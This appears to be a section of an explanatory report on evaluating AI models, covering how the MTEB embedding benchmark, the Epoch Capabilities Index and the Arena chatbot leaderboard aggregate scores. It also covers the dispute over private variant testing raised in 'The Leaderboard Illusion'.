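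The original *MTEB* (2022) had eight types of task, including retrieval, classification and clustering, and covered 112 languages. Its developers tested over 30 models and found that none was best at everything. By 2026 MTEB covered images as well as text, and more than 1,000 languages. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) counted 1,037 languages on the multilingual leaderboard, 798 of which had only one dataset. Most of those datasets test bitext mining (matching sentences with their translations).

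### How a task gets in

Most of the growth came from an open collaboration that produced more than 500 tasks (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, *MMTEB*, 2025). A contributor submits a dataset, the code for testing models on it, and details such as its source, its licence and who labelled it.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) describe MTEB's automated checks in *Maintaining MTEB*. Software confirms that each dataset has the right format, has complete details and is hosted on Hugging Face. It also tests new code on Linux and Windows, using toy tasks of two or three examples and fake models that produce random vectors. These checks catch broken code with little computation, but they can't detect wrong labels.

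At least one of MTEB's main contributors reviews each task, and two small multilingual models have to run on it. Reviewers investigate when a score is within 2% of guessing or nearly perfect, or when both models score about the same, because any of these could point to a bug or bad data. Models can also score near the level of guessing because a task is hard, so reviewers may still accept it, if possible after consulting someone who knows the language. CALAMITA's error analyses were far more thorough, but would be difficult to organise for 500 tasks.

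More than 170 people have contributed to MTEB. In the multilingual expansion, contributors earned points towards authorship. Every dataset was worth the same number of points, even though some were ready to use and others needed reformatting and several rounds of review. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that this rewarded people for choosing the easy ones.

### What a new task does to old scores

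Adding a task to MTEB doesn't automatically change any model's score, because each benchmark within MTEB has its own list of tasks, drawn from a larger collection. The multilingual benchmark began with 550 candidate tasks. The maintainers removed those that used machine-translated datasets, had unclear licences or covered specialised subjects such as code, which left 343. They then repeatedly removed the task whose scores were easiest to predict from scores on the others, unless a language would have lost its only task of that type. The final list has 132 tasks.

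The second English version went through a similar process and shrank from 56 tasks to 41. The maintainers also cut down the document collections. Evaluating a model with 7 billion parameters now takes about three hours on one H100 chip, while the first version took up to two days on an older A100. The two versions ranked the tested models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), but not similarly enough to mix their scores in one table.

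MTEB also tracks four kinds of version:

| What may change | How MTEB handles it |
|---|---|
| The test procedure for a task | The changed task becomes a new version |
| The data | The code points to an exact revision of the dataset |
| The model | The result names a checkpoint or a version of the company's service |
| MTEB's own software | The result records the version number |

This is much stricter than Community Evals, where stating the version of the questions is optional. MTEB still can't confirm the version of a model that a company offers only as an online service. Minor software updates are supposed to leave existing results unchanged, but Chung and colleagues admit that some broke compatibility during the multilingual expansion, which frustrated regular users.

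### Sending in results

MTEB used to collect scores that developers reported on their Hugging Face pages. According to Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation with MTEB*, contributors now add a model description that includes the training datasets, run the tests with MTEB's software, and submit the result files to a public repository. In *Adding a model*, MTEB also asks them to confirm that the model is publicly available and that they have reproduced at least one published result, if there is one.

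Other people can question the submitted files before the maintainers accept them, and the leaderboard updates daily. The paper does not describe a routine rerun of each submission, so a careful forgery could be accepted. If the model is open, anyone could expose the forgery later by retesting it.

The move to central result files showed that a shared procedure can be unfair. Some embedding models need "query:" before a question and "passage:" before a document, and others need different instructions for different types of task. MTEB's software originally didn't support such prefixes, and the BGE family of models scored much worse than its developers had reported. Once the maintainers added support, they could reproduce the reported scores. The procedure now differs between models because each one runs with the instructions it was built for. This flexibility also gives developers some room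 to tune their instructions to the test.

### The zero-shot score

Many MTEB tasks come from public datasets with separate training and test portions. Training on the training portion isn't contamination in the usual sense, because the model hasn't seen the test items. But it has practised on very similar ones, so its score says less about how it would do on unfamiliar text. MTEB measures this with a zero-shot score:

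z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (all datasets in the benchmark)

The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a zero-shot score of 95% on the second English version, which is consistent with training on two of the 41 datasets. Chung and colleagues plotted zero-shot scores against average results on the first English version and found that the highest-ranked models had been trained on benchmark tasks. They suggest that some lower-ranked models might do better on new kinds of text. The second English version gives some support for this. Its maintainers left out MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which developers often train on, and several small English models that had probably been trained on them did worse.

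The maintainers first used the score as a filter, so the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% or whose training data was unknown. This hid models whose developers admitted to using one benchmark dataset but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. After users objected that this punished honesty, the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display of the scores.

The score is still a coarse measure. It depends on what developers disclose, and it counts a dataset in full whether the model trained on a hundred of its examples or a million. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues add that it can miss artificial training data generated to resemble the benchmark.

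### The mean and the Borda count

MTEB's tasks use different measures, such as accuracy for classification and, for retrieval, nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. A plain mean gives a point on each measure the same weight. Among the 12 models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested on the multilingual benchmark, the winner scored 80.1 in bitext mining and the sixth-placed model scored 52.1. In multilabel classification, where a text can have several labels, the same two models scored 22.9 and 16.4. A bitext task therefore affects the mean much more than a multilabel one.

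MTEB's leaderboard instead sorts models by Borda count, a method from elections. On each task, a model gets points for its rank. With three models, for example, first place can earn 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Only the order matters, so tasks with widely spread scores have no extra influence.

The two methods can rank models differently. In that comparison, multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth with 830 Borda points and multilingual-e5-small came seventh with 784, but the second had the higher mean, 55.5 against 52.0. The first did relatively well on more tasks, but the second avoided some very low scores, so someone who needs one model for many languages might reasonably prefer it.

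The Borda count is also open to the problem Hardt described, in which adding a weak model reorders stronger ones. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented models from earlier, take five tasks, and a third model called Cedar joins them later:

| Task | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 68 | 64 | 45 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 | 58 |
| 4 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| 5 | 53 | 55 | 54 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 65.4 | 53.6 |
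| Borda points before Cedar | 3 | 2 | – |
| Borda points with Cedar | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Without Cedar, Alder wins three tasks and Birch wins two. When Cedar is added, it finishes last on the three tasks Alder won and between the other two models on the two Birch won. Birch now finishes two places ahead of Alder on each task it wins and only one place behind on the others, so it takes the lead even though neither model's scores have changed. Alder has the higher mean score both before and after Cedar is added.

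Cedar also loses to Birch on every task, so it could be a smaller version of Birch from the same developer. Adding weaker relatives of a model can therefore help its ranking, even if no one intends this. Such relatives are common on MTEB. For instance, Octen-Embedding-8B is a further-trained version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and several other entries build on the same Mistral model.

As in BIG-bench, task types with more entries count for more. Classification accounts for 43 of the 132 multilingual tasks, so it gets about a third of the weight in the mean and about a third of the votes in the Borda count. The leaderboard also offers a mean that weights all task types equally.

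Gjorgjevikj and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using results from December 2025. They kept only open models with no declared training on the relevant tasks, and ranked them under 15 schemes that combined five ranking methods with three ways of weighting datasets. They also grouped datasets that ranked models in nearly the same way and repeated the rankings with one dataset from each group. Five of the nine English clustering datasets fell into a single group, so a plain average counts much the same evidence five times.

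The resulting orders correlated closely with MTEB's own for classification (0.93 to 0.97), but less so for retrieval (0.50 to 0.92) and English clustering (0.45 to 0.72). A model's clustering rank therefore depends heavily on how the maintainers combine the results, while its classification rank is fairly stable. German, Spanish and Hindi had only one clustering dataset each, so nobody could test whether choosing different datasets would change the order.

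### When results are missing

New tasks leave gaps in the results of older models that haven't been run on them. In the example above, suppose Birch has results only for the first three tasks. Its mean is then 70.0, three points above Alder's 67.0, even though Alder scored higher on all three. Birch looks better because its mean leaves out the two tasks with the lowest scores. Counting the missing results as zero would be no fairer, since Birch's mean would drop to 42.0.

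MTEB's leaderboard has left the average blank when a model is missing results for some tasks. In *incomplete evaluation results*, yin2024 asked why many models had no average, and a maintainer replied that some submissions were incomplete and other models had been too expensive to run. Anyone could fill the gaps, and the software now makes this easier by downloading existing results and running only the missing tasks. Someone still has to pay for the computing, though, and the gaps remain for models that have been withdrawn.

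*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues) proposes filling each gap in the results with an estimate based on the available rankings, then ranking the models by Borda count. This uses partial results, but the final order still depends on which models are in the table.

### Item response theory

Designers of school exams have the same problem, because students who sit different papers need comparable marks. Their usual solution is item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is at the same time. In its common two-parameter form,

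P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to rank chatbots from visitors' votes, has much the same form, with an opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty.

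| Item | a | b | Chance for a model with θ = 0 | Chance for a model with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard and sharp | 3 | 1 | 5% | 95% |

The last two items are equally difficult, but the third is far more useful for determining which of these two models is better. An item with a very low *a* gives the maintainers little information because, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out, even some strong models fail it. One possible reason they fail is a wrong answer key.

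Once the difficulties are known, models can be compared without taking the same test. Suppose every item has a = 1, and the items in an old task all have difficulty b = 0. Alder gets 73% of them right, which puts its ability at 1. The maintainers then add a new task. Birch takes both and gets 50% on the old items and 27% on the new ones. Its score on the old items puts its ability at 0, so the new items must have a difficulty of 1. Later, Cedar takes only the new task and gets 73%, which puts its ability at 2. Cedar's estimated ability is one point higher than Alder's, although they got the same percentage right and had no questions in common.

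The old items serve as anchors in this example. They connect the two tasks because their difficulty stayed fixed and Birch answered both the old and the new items. If no model had taken both tasks, the new scores could not be placed on the old scale.

The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so two separate analyses can produce numbers that look incompatible. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial, gives three solutions. Analysts can estimate each test separately and convert one scale into the other, re-estimate both tests together, or keep the shared items fixed at their values from the first test. The third option, fixed parameter calibration, is the most convenient for a growing benchmark because published abilities don't have to change.

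### Growing Pains: testing the method on old leaderboards

In *Growing Pains* (2026), Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tried fixed parameter calibration on two collections of existing results. One covered 395 models on the six datasets of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and the other covered 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, which they treated as separate datasets. They added the datasets one at a time in random order, as if each had just been published.

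Their version of the formula gives each model several abilities instead of one. It replaces a(θ − b) with a weighted sum of those abilities plus a constant for the item. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the item parameters for the first dataset from the answers of reference models, which have taken all of it.
2. Group items with similar parameters and choose the most typical item from each group as an anchor.
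3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its parameters while holding those of the existing anchors fixed, then choose anchors from it too.
4. Give a new model only the anchors, estimate its abilities and predict its score on the full datasets.

With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Habba and colleagues compared the method with estimating all parameters again at each step, and with simply averaging a model's score on a random sample of questions. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted order of the models and the true one:

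| Collection | Questions per dataset | Random sample | Estimating everything again | Fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Keeping the old parameters fixed barely reduced accuracy. The method's advantage over a random sample was useful for very short tests but was nearly gone by 200 questions, and for MMLU it was gone at 50. A maintainer who can run a few hundred questions per dataset may not need the method to estimate scores on that dataset. But a random sample can't put models tested on different datasets on one scale.

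Six datasets with 100 anchors each make a test of 600 questions, about 2% of the full 28,859. Each new dataset adds 100 questions for any model that takes all the anchors, but older models don't have to be run again.

Someone must still test enough reference models on each new dataset in full. For the Open LLM Leaderboard collection, the method gave unstable results with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination as anchors produced much larger errors, because those items cover only a small part of the range.

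The hardest case is a new model that is much better than all the reference models. The experiment didn't cover this case, since its test models came from the same collections as the reference models. If a model gets every anchor right, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite. The documentation for the statistics package mirt, *Fixed-item calibration method*, recommends its version of the technique only when the new test-takers resemble the old ones, but language models change a lot from one year to the next. For a model outside the range of the anchors, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes using a search program to create new items that the model passes about half the time. The reference models' answers then place those items on the old scale.

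Fixed anchors also make contamination more damaging. If developers train on a few hundred published anchors, their model gets a high ability estimate, and this raises its predicted score on thousands of questions it has never answered.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory normally needs a right-or-wrong result for every item, and many benchmarks publish only averages. (Where such records exist, as in parts of Every Eval Ever's pooled results, researchers can analyse them item by item.) The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, works with the averages. It treats each benchmark as if it were one large item:

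expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but saturates sooner.

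If some models have scores on both an old test and a harder new one, the formula can estimate how much harder the new one is. It can then compare a model that took only the old test with a model that took only the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain mean of each model's available scores would mostly reflect which tests it had taken.

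The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from other leaderboards and relies on developers' own figures for 14. It prepares the scores in three ways:

- It rescales them against chance, as in BIG-bench.
- If a benchmark has a known error rate, it rescales the scores so that the highest achievable one counts as 100%. FrontierMath's first version had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.
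- If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different hosts or reasoning settings, it uses the highest.

The last rule is meant to capture a model's best performance, but it also favours models tested many times, since they have more chances of a lucky result. A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90% to appear, because scores near either end are weak evidence of its level.

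To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval. Unlike fixed parameter calibration, this method uses two models as anchors, and Epoch AI re-estimates all the benchmark difficulties for each update. A new benchmark can therefore change the score of a model that nobody has retested, so any quoted ECI score should come with a date. Unrepresentative results for either anchor model would shift or stretch the whole scale.

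As with BIG-bench's subtasks, splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, a problem Ho and colleagues point out. Epoch AI avoids the most obvious case by using only the newer score when a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath, but the index still includes some closely related benchmarks, such as OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0.

### Does one ability explain all the scores?

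The index assumes that a single number can describe a model. If that were true, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, apart from noise, because the expected score always rises with capability.

MTEB fails this test. In the multilingual comparison, multilingual-mpnet-base had the best score of all 12 models in pair classification (judging whether two texts have the same meaning) but trailed the leader by 28 points in bitext mining. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute its uneven results mainly to training focused on a narrow set of languages. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues studied five languages and found that different models led in retrieval, bitext mining and similarity. Only llama-embed-nemotron-8b did consistently well across tasks in all five languages. A single ability score would therefore hide the information that most users need.

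The assumption works better for general language models. Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified's programming problems, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a second factor behind the scores and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

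*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that most tests on the first Open LLM Leaderboard measured something similar, but TruthfulQA was an exception. TruthfulQA checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, so general ability may matter less there.

The overall fit is good partly because the models being compared are very unequal. A model from 2025 is better than one from 2023 at almost everything, so a single number captures the difference well. A single number is much less informative about two leading models released in the same month, which can differ more in specialisation than in general ability.

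Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with time horizons estimated by the research group METR, which were not then part of the index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes people. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond alone. This was good evidence that the index measured more than skill at exams. METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs, so they can no longer serve as an independent check.

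One response is to estimate several abilities. Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for every model. The four-axis index also includes human test-takers. Some benchmarks that are hard for AI models are trivial for humans, so no single order of difficulty could fit both groups.

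Even individual items can break the assumption. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a test for this in translated benchmarks. The test aligns each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. It then checks for other items that are still harder or easier than in English by more than chance would explain. Such items would make bad anchors because their difficulty depends on who is answering or in which language.

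Describing the models by several abilities is more accurate than using one, but it doesn't produce a ranking. If Alder is better at coding and Birch at mathematics, someone still has to decide how much each skill should count.

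## Arena: ranking chatbots from visitors' votes

Arena has ranked chatbots by visitors' votes since 2023. Visitors choose what to ask, so they determine how much each skill counts towards the ranking. The research organisation LMSYS launched the site as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. It has separate leaderboards for images, video, search, web development and agents.

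### What happens in a battle

A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, calling a tie or rejecting both answers as bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the rankings.

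Arena has no answer key, so it avoids the answer-key errors that affect Humanity's Last Exam. However, visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and they can't always tell which answer is true. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account.

Voters have also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. This supports Arena's choice to rank models by comparing answers instead of asking whether each answer is good enough.

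### How votes become scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score R and predicts the result of any battle:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Arena's scores use the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, or a 91% chance. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, which gave Carbon a 51% chance of beating Argon. Carbon's chance against the tenth-place model, which had 1,501 points, was only about 54%.

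Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. At those scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose the invented models Alder, Birch and Cedar meet in 100 battles per pair. Alder beats Birch 60 times and Cedar 60 times, and Birch beats Cedar 60 times.

A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points. But if Alder leads Birch by 70 points and Birch leads Cedar by 70, Alder must lead Cedar by 140 and should win 69% of their battles. The best compromise puts Alder 47 points above Birch and Birch 47 above Cedar. With those leads, Alder should win 57 battles against Birch and 63 against Cedar, which adds up to its actual total of 120.

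Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. They add that because only the differences between scores matter, Arena fixed the scale by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114.

Ordinary Elo ratings and TextArena's TrueSkill ratings change after each match. Arena recalculates its scores from all the votes together, and a vote from 2024 counts as much as one from last week. New votes can therefore change the score of a model that took part in none of them, just as new benchmarks can on the Epoch Capabilities Index. LMArena has published its ranking code but releases only some of the votes, so outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce the full leaderboard. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of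 Michigan, 2025) reports that different ranking methods can give different results from the same votes. Kaggle Game Arena applies Bradley–Terry ratings to ten games at once.

A single score per model predicts votes least accurately between closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, a lead of 105 points, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%, or 73 points. One explanation is that similar models differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details and agree more often. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters more to developers who use the scores to estimate how often a new version will beat the old one.

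### Intervals, rank spreads and reweighting

If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is and have well-established scores, the standard error of its score is roughly 347/√n points after n decisive votes. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points and the 95% confidence interval is ±22 points. The top ten models in November 2026 were within 26 points of one another, so 1,000 votes would not be nearly enough to place a new model among them.

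Arena therefore shows a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose Alder has 1,500 ± 8 points, Birch 1,495 ± 6 and Cedar 1,480 ± 5. Alder and Birch could each be first or second, and Cedar is third. The method is cautious because it assumes that one model was as lucky as possible while all the others were as unlucky as possible.

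Some models also appear in far more battles than others. This would matter little if one score per model predicted every win rate correctly, but in the example above it doesn't. If Alder and Birch meet 10,000 times instead of 100, and all three win rates stay at 60%, the fit closely matches that pair's win rate, and Alder's lead over Birch grows from 47 points to 70.

Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often its two models are matched. If the three pairs count equally again, the lead returns to 47. The weighting also widens the interval, because a few votes between rarely matched models now have a lot of influence.

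### Adjusting for style, position and developer

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With one such term, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri − b·x)/400))

Here x is the difference in style between the two answers, and b is how strongly voters favor that style, in points per unit. The software estimates b and the scores together from all the votes. Suppose Alder wins 60% of its battles against Birch, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are usually longer. If the extra length accounts for 30 of those points, Alder's adjusted lead is 40.

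LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Chen, Chiang and Li acknowledge that the analysis can't rule out that cheerful answers are also better ones. Likewise, a longer answer may contain a useful explanation, and adjusting for length would then remove credit that the model deserved. The effects of style also vary with the kind of question. In August 2025 Arena went back to plain Bradley–Terry scores on its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

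Two more terms came with a new source of votes. Besides battles, Arena offers direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model. In March 2026 it began an experiment that turns 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. After voting, the visitor returns to the direct chat, according to Arena's help pages (Arena, 2026). Arena began counting these votes on 12 May 2026 and planned to add those from March to May gradually over the next month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

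The new votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model the voter had just been chatting with. Randomly placing the answers cancels most of the first bias over many battles. It can't cancel the second, because visitors choose which model to chat with, so the most popular developers would benefit most often. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

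The terms do not undo the change in what people ask. The converted chats have longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and visitors can't vote for a tie. A model's score could therefore change in May or June 2026 because Arena was measuring a somewhat different mix of work.

### Listing rules in late 2026

By October, Arena had replaced its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), with a newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The new rules admit only "first-party foundation models", which presumably excludes the modified versions of other companies' models that once filled the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models must also be available to the global public, whereas the April text required only general availability. Arena dropped a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and another that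 cited extra battles for new or leading models as an example of a permitted adjustment to the sampling.

A model qualifies if its weights are public, or if anyone can use it through a programming interface or a service such as a chatbot app. Developers can also release a model early on Arena if they publicly announce that general release will follow within two weeks, confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and keep it available for at least 30 days.

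Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a public model, and usually more, before listing it. Once testing begins, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score whether it is good or bad.

In a private test, an unreleased model competes under an anonymous label until it has enough votes, again at least 1,000, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results and some of the conversations, and removes the model. Developers may test several variants. If a tested model is later released, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until it has enough new votes, but does not say how many that is. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models, so private variants could take part in up to 80% of battles.

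### Discarded votes and redefined metrics

Arena has recorded its changes of method in the changelog since July 2025. Several entries describe votes that it removed from the calculation:

| Date | Votes removed | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Surplus copies of the most common prompts | About 10% of all votes |
| July 2025 | Battles in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity | Less than 4% of all votes |
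| September 2025 | Votes by people with statistically abnormal voting patterns | None given |
| October 2025 | Battles between two copies of the same model | Very few votes |
| July 2026 | Votes on Claude Fable 5 from before 1 July, on four leaderboards | None given |

The last case is unusual because it concerns one model. Arena had added Claude Fable 5 to most of these leaderboards in June, and did not explain in the changelog why it discarded the earlier votes. In January 2026 Arena also began applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and reported that this changed the rankings very little.

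A new definition had larger effects on Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026. This leaderboard uses signals from real work sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent produces. One signal, Bash Recovery, originally measured how many turns an agent needed to recover from a failed command. An agent that never failed got no credit. If Alder failed on 2 of 100 commands and took two turns to recover each time, while Birch failed on 20 and recovered in one turn, the old measure would put Birch ahead.

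In October 2026 Arena replaced this with Bash Reliability, which counts failures per command and puts Alder ahead. It also began using a language model to detect failures, because the old rules had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as errors. Many models changed places. Two weeks earlier, Arena had fixed a similar fault in Steerability, which had rewarded agents for correcting mistakes but not for avoiding them. In both cases it promised to recalculate and publish the old scores, as Hugging Face did for MATH, so that old and new models stay comparable.

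### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most serious criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025). Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and others were at universities and a non-profit laboratory. They combined records of 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find private models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site and used the models' answers about their own identity.

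"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. A developer with many variants could publish only the best one's score.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how much data each developer received, based on the share of battles its models appeared in. Google's share was 19.2% and OpenAI's was 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had 29.7% between them. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI could appear in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka.

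These data are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% turned up again word for word in January. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training the same and varied only the share of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

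| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain in the paper's summary. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve, so the model had mostly learned to answer the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors write. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. That is correct, and the result is no reason to expect a 112% gain on Arena itself, but the experiment is still good evidence that the data help.

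### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Selective publication raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. If a developer tests 27 identical models, each score equals the true value plus normally distributed noise. The best score is less than x standard errors above the true value only if all 27 scores are. The probability of this is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.975, so the median best score is 1.95 standard errors above the true value. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.0.

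The standard error formula given earlier converts this into points:

| Identical variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

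LMArena's own simulation gave a similar result, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues had claimed much larger gains, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Their simulation drew the variants' scores from a normal distribution whose spread they had chosen. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena pointed out that this choice determined the result, and that the simulation mixed random noise with real differences between variants. LMArena also argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

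LMArena was right about the simulation. Its estimated excess also shrinks as fresh votes are added, if the test votes stay in the pool. With 3,000 test votes and 27,000 fresh ones, an excess of 13 points falls to 1.3. But a new model gets most of its publicity in its first days, and in November 2026 an excess of 13 points would have lifted the eighth-placed model to third.

Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic on Arena. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was noise. The two accounts are compatible, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

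### Llama 4 and what changed afterwards

Picking the best variant is even more misleading when the public gets a different one. In April 2025 Meta's entry on the leaderboard was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to please voters, not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its policy. The written confirmation that LMArena now requires for early releases addresses this problem directly, but it depends on the developer's honesty.

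The table sets LMArena's replies beside the charges made by Singh and colleagues, along with the rules in late 2026.

| Charge | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few favoured developers could test many variants privately | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could do so if there was capacity | The rules explicitly allow several variants, with no fixed limit |
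| Developers could hide bad scores | Arena only publishes results for public models | Private results still go only to the developer |
| Choosing the best variant inflates the score | The effect is about 11 points and fades | Scores are "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive |
| Large companies' models appear too often | The best models appear more often to give visitors a better experience | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments, and the fit reweights battles |
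| Open models get too little of the data | Open models account for 40.9%, not 8.8% | No quota for open models |
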